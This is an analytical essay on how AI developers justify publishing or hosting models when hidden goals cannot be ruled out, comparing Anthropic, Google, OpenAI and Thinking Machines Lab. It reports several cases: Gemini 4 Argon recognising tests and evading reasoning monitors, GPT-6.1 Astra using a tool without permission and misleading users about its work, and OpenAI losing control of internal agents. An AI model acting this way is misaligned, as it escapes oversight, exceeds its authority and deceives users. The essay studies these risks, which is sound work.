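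The comparison is partly reasonable, because if Opus 5 can do no more than Fable 5, a hidden goal in Opus 5 could probably do no more harm. But lower ability doesn't make a hidden goal less likely. A weaker model could have picked up a goal in its own training that the stronger one doesn't have. Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 are some protection against this, though they have the same weakness as all such tests. The ratings also depend on each other, so if Anthropic was wrong about Fable 5, it may be wrong about Opus 5 too.

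A forum post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, makes a similar complaint about an earlier model. Anthropic wrote no new risk report for Opus 4.8 because it judged that the model did not advance beyond Mythos Preview. The critic doubts that some of the behavioural measures capture what they are meant to, and points out that the model may have known it was being tested and that the judges were similar models. The critic argues only that Anthropic's reassurance goes further than its evidence, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe, and this criticism seems fair.

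Google published a much longer justification for Gemini 4 Argon. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers outside testing, monitoring after launch, enforcement against accounts and measures to control the model itself, so it addresses duties after deployment as well as evidence before it. Google also withheld the model from the general public at first, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. Restricting access limits the harm if something is wrong, but it also makes a rare trigger less likely to turn up before the wider launch, because fewer people are using the model in fewer ways.

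thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, read all this with some irritation. He found that Google had picked whichever older model made Argon look better on a given measure, most clearly for sycophancy, and that the company could not rule out several of its own danger thresholds. Argon did well on everyday measures of alignment, and he didn't think it alarmingly dangerous. But it recognised tests much more often than its predecessor, and when it had a motive it could often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning, although its work on hard problems suffered.

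That last finding matters more for the assurance bar than the disputed comparisons. A host's claim to a lower bar depends on detecting faults after deployment, and reading the model's reasoning is one of the main ways to do that. If the model can evade the monitor, the host has less control than its list of safeguards suggests. Since a lower bar has to be earned, the host should then have to show more evidence before deployment. The loss of performance helps, because a model that has to think without writing much down may be worse at long schemes, but nobody should rely on that lasting.

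### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a hosted model it had planned to launch in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for how it told users about the work it had done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often than earlier models.

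In one task the model tried to use a tool or service without proper permission, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), a Hungarian summary of American press reports. It was also more inclined to mislead users about what it had and hadn't done.

OpenAI could have hosted the model, watched it closely and withdrawn it if things went badly. It held the model back anyway, so at least one host doesn't think being able to withdraw a model is enough. The model's second fault, misreporting its own actions, is a good reason for that view. A host learns about trouble partly from what the model tells its users, so it could withdraw this model as quickly as any other but would take longer to learn that it should.

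The decision is weaker evidence about hidden goals, since the faults showed up in tests. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny at the time for what its agents had done over the summer, and a company with fewer reporters watching might have launched. Origo reports that OpenAI may use the underlying model for further training. That does no harm if the misleading habit came from the later stages of training, but if it began in the base model, a successor could inherit it, perhaps in a form that the same tests no longer catch.

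### How developers justify publishing

Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up led by Mira Murati, published an open model called Inkling on 15 July 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the lab's own tests, an experiment that retrained the model to bring out its most dangerous abilities, and early access for four outside organisations. Scale AI looked at general misuse, Handshake AI at conversations with vulnerable people, and FAR.AI at weapons and hacking. Apollo Research tested for loss of control, including scheming, sabotage and whether the model could tell that it was being tested. This is more outside testing for misalignment than one would expect from the usual argument about open weights.

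Thinking Machines Lab assessed whether publishing Inkling would add material risk to what existing open models already posed, rather than whether Inkling was safe in itself, and concluded that added risk was unlikely. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that the company compared the model's agentic ability, strategic deception and capacity for sabotage with those of public frontier models, and found Inkling "materially below" them. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, remarked that the card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories.

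Asking how much risk a model adds to what is already available works well for misuse. A criminal who can already download GLM-5.2 gains little from Inkling if it is no better at hacking. The test is a poor fit for hidden goals, because a hidden goal in one model doesn't make a hidden goal in another any less dangerous. For that risk, the finding that Inkling is well below the frontier is more useful, since it limits the harm Inkling could do in pursuing any goal.

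Anthropic also made this argument for Opus 5. One company is publishing its model and the other is hosting, but each reassures the public by pointing to a stronger model already in use. Neither comparison gives any reason to think the stronger model is free of hidden goals. Unlike the publisher, Anthropic could withdraw its model if it turned out to be wrong about both models.

Thinking Machines Lab's general rule is to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each stage. A developer might begin with monitored API access, then let customers retrain the model on the developer's own machines, then open it to vetted defenders, and publish the weights last. A model held back today might become safe to publish once the rest of the world has better defences. For hidden goals, the equivalent of better defences would be better methods of finding those goals. Without such methods, a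 developer could observe a year of good behaviour from a hosted model and still be unable to tell whether it had no hidden goals or was waiting to act on them.

The tiered proposal by Özcan and colleagues is similar but gives governments a larger role. Openness would be "in proportion to demonstrated safety". Safety institutes would set thresholds and test methods, perhaps through safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system meets a stated standard. Most models could stay fully open. For frontier models that are above a threshold but still have clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download the weights, much as medical databases such as the UK Biobank admit only approved users. Others could experiment with the models in a sandbox without having the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

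They wrote mainly about misuse, where vetting keeps out the people who would do harm. Against a hidden goal, vetting is almost as useful because it produces a list of who has the model. A developer that knows which forty laboratories hold its weights can write to all of them when it discovers a fault, and honest researchers will delete the file. Such a list can easily become incomplete, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA. Requiring demonstrated safety, though, has the same problem as any demand for evidence about hidden goals. If nobody can show that a model has none, a strict reading would leave every capable model in the most restricted tier.

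### Hard cases

So far "open" and "hosted" have meant two clear arrangements. Many real deployments fall between them, and the three rules give quite different results for those deployments.

| Case | Who can stop the copies | Equal tests | Proportionate evidence | Earned discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed weights on a customer's isolated machines | The customer | Same tests | Unclear, since nobody has published anything but the developer can't withdraw it alone | None, unless the customer can detect and stop faults |
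| Open model served by API | The host for its own service, nobody for the rest | Same tests | Publisher's bar | Possible for the service, none for publication |
| Hosted service that keeps no logs | The host, after somebody complains | Same tests | Host's lower bar | Small |
| Company-internal agent | The company, unless the agent escapes | No tests, if they apply only before release | Host's lower bar | Only if monitoring works without the agent's cooperation |
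| Small open model far behind the frontier | Nobody | Exempt | Publisher's bar if read strictly, light in practice | None, but little evidence needed because little harm is possible |

One bank might license a proprietary model and run it on machines with no outside connection, while another runs a downloaded open model on similar machines. If either model has a hidden goal, its developer can't see what the model is doing, patch it or switch it off, so each bank depends on its own staff. Help Net Security quotes Microsoft and Nvidia as saying that "weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk", and that the difference lies in who provides the controls. The licensed model has one advantage, because its developer knows who holds every copy and can contact them. That advantage also depends on control over the copies, so it would disappear if the bank's file leaked.

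Inkling can be downloaded or used through Thinking Machines' own service and other providers. Even its compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, so many users will go through a host. Those users get most of the protection that customers of a closed model get, because the host can log and filter their use and withdraw access. These controls might justify a lower bar for evidence when judging the host's own service, but not when judging Thinking Machines' decision to publish the model, because the host can't control copies running elsewhere. A regulator who looked only at whether the model is open would miss that hosting and publishing are separate decisions.

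A hosted service that keeps no logs has only some of the advantages that could justify a lower bar for evidence. The host can stop the model in minutes and check each request with an automatic filter, but when someone reports strange behavior, it can't search last month's conversations to see whether the same thing has happened before. Proportionate evidence gives this host the same lower bar as one that keeps full records, whereas under an earned discount it would do badly in the drill, because it would find the planted mistake only if a customer complained. Customers may have good privacy reasons for wanting no logs, but a host that keeps none needs better evidence before deployment.

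A company's internal agent is as closed as a model can be, since nobody outside has the weights or even an account. If the tests apply only before release, as in Amodei's proposal, an agent that never goes on sale is never subject to them, although it may have access to the code that trains its successors. Google DeepMind (2025) reviews safety cases before outside launches once a model reaches certain danger levels, and it has moved to close this gap by extending the practice to large internal deployments of models that could do advanced AI research. The extension seems right, because OpenAI's agents were internal in July when the company lost control of them through a flaw in its own package server.

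Judging the small open model by control alone gives the wrong answer. Nobody can recall it or rule out a hidden goal in it, but hardly anyone would hold it back for that reason. Releasing it requires little evidence because it can do little harm, and Tse and colleagues accordingly ask only for simplified evaluation and self-governance for models well below the frontier.

They caution, though, that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even if each is acceptable on its own. This applies especially to published weights, because published models accumulate, whereas a host retires its old models and so has a roughly constant number to worry about. The small models published in 2026 will still be on people's machines when there are much better tools to connect them to.
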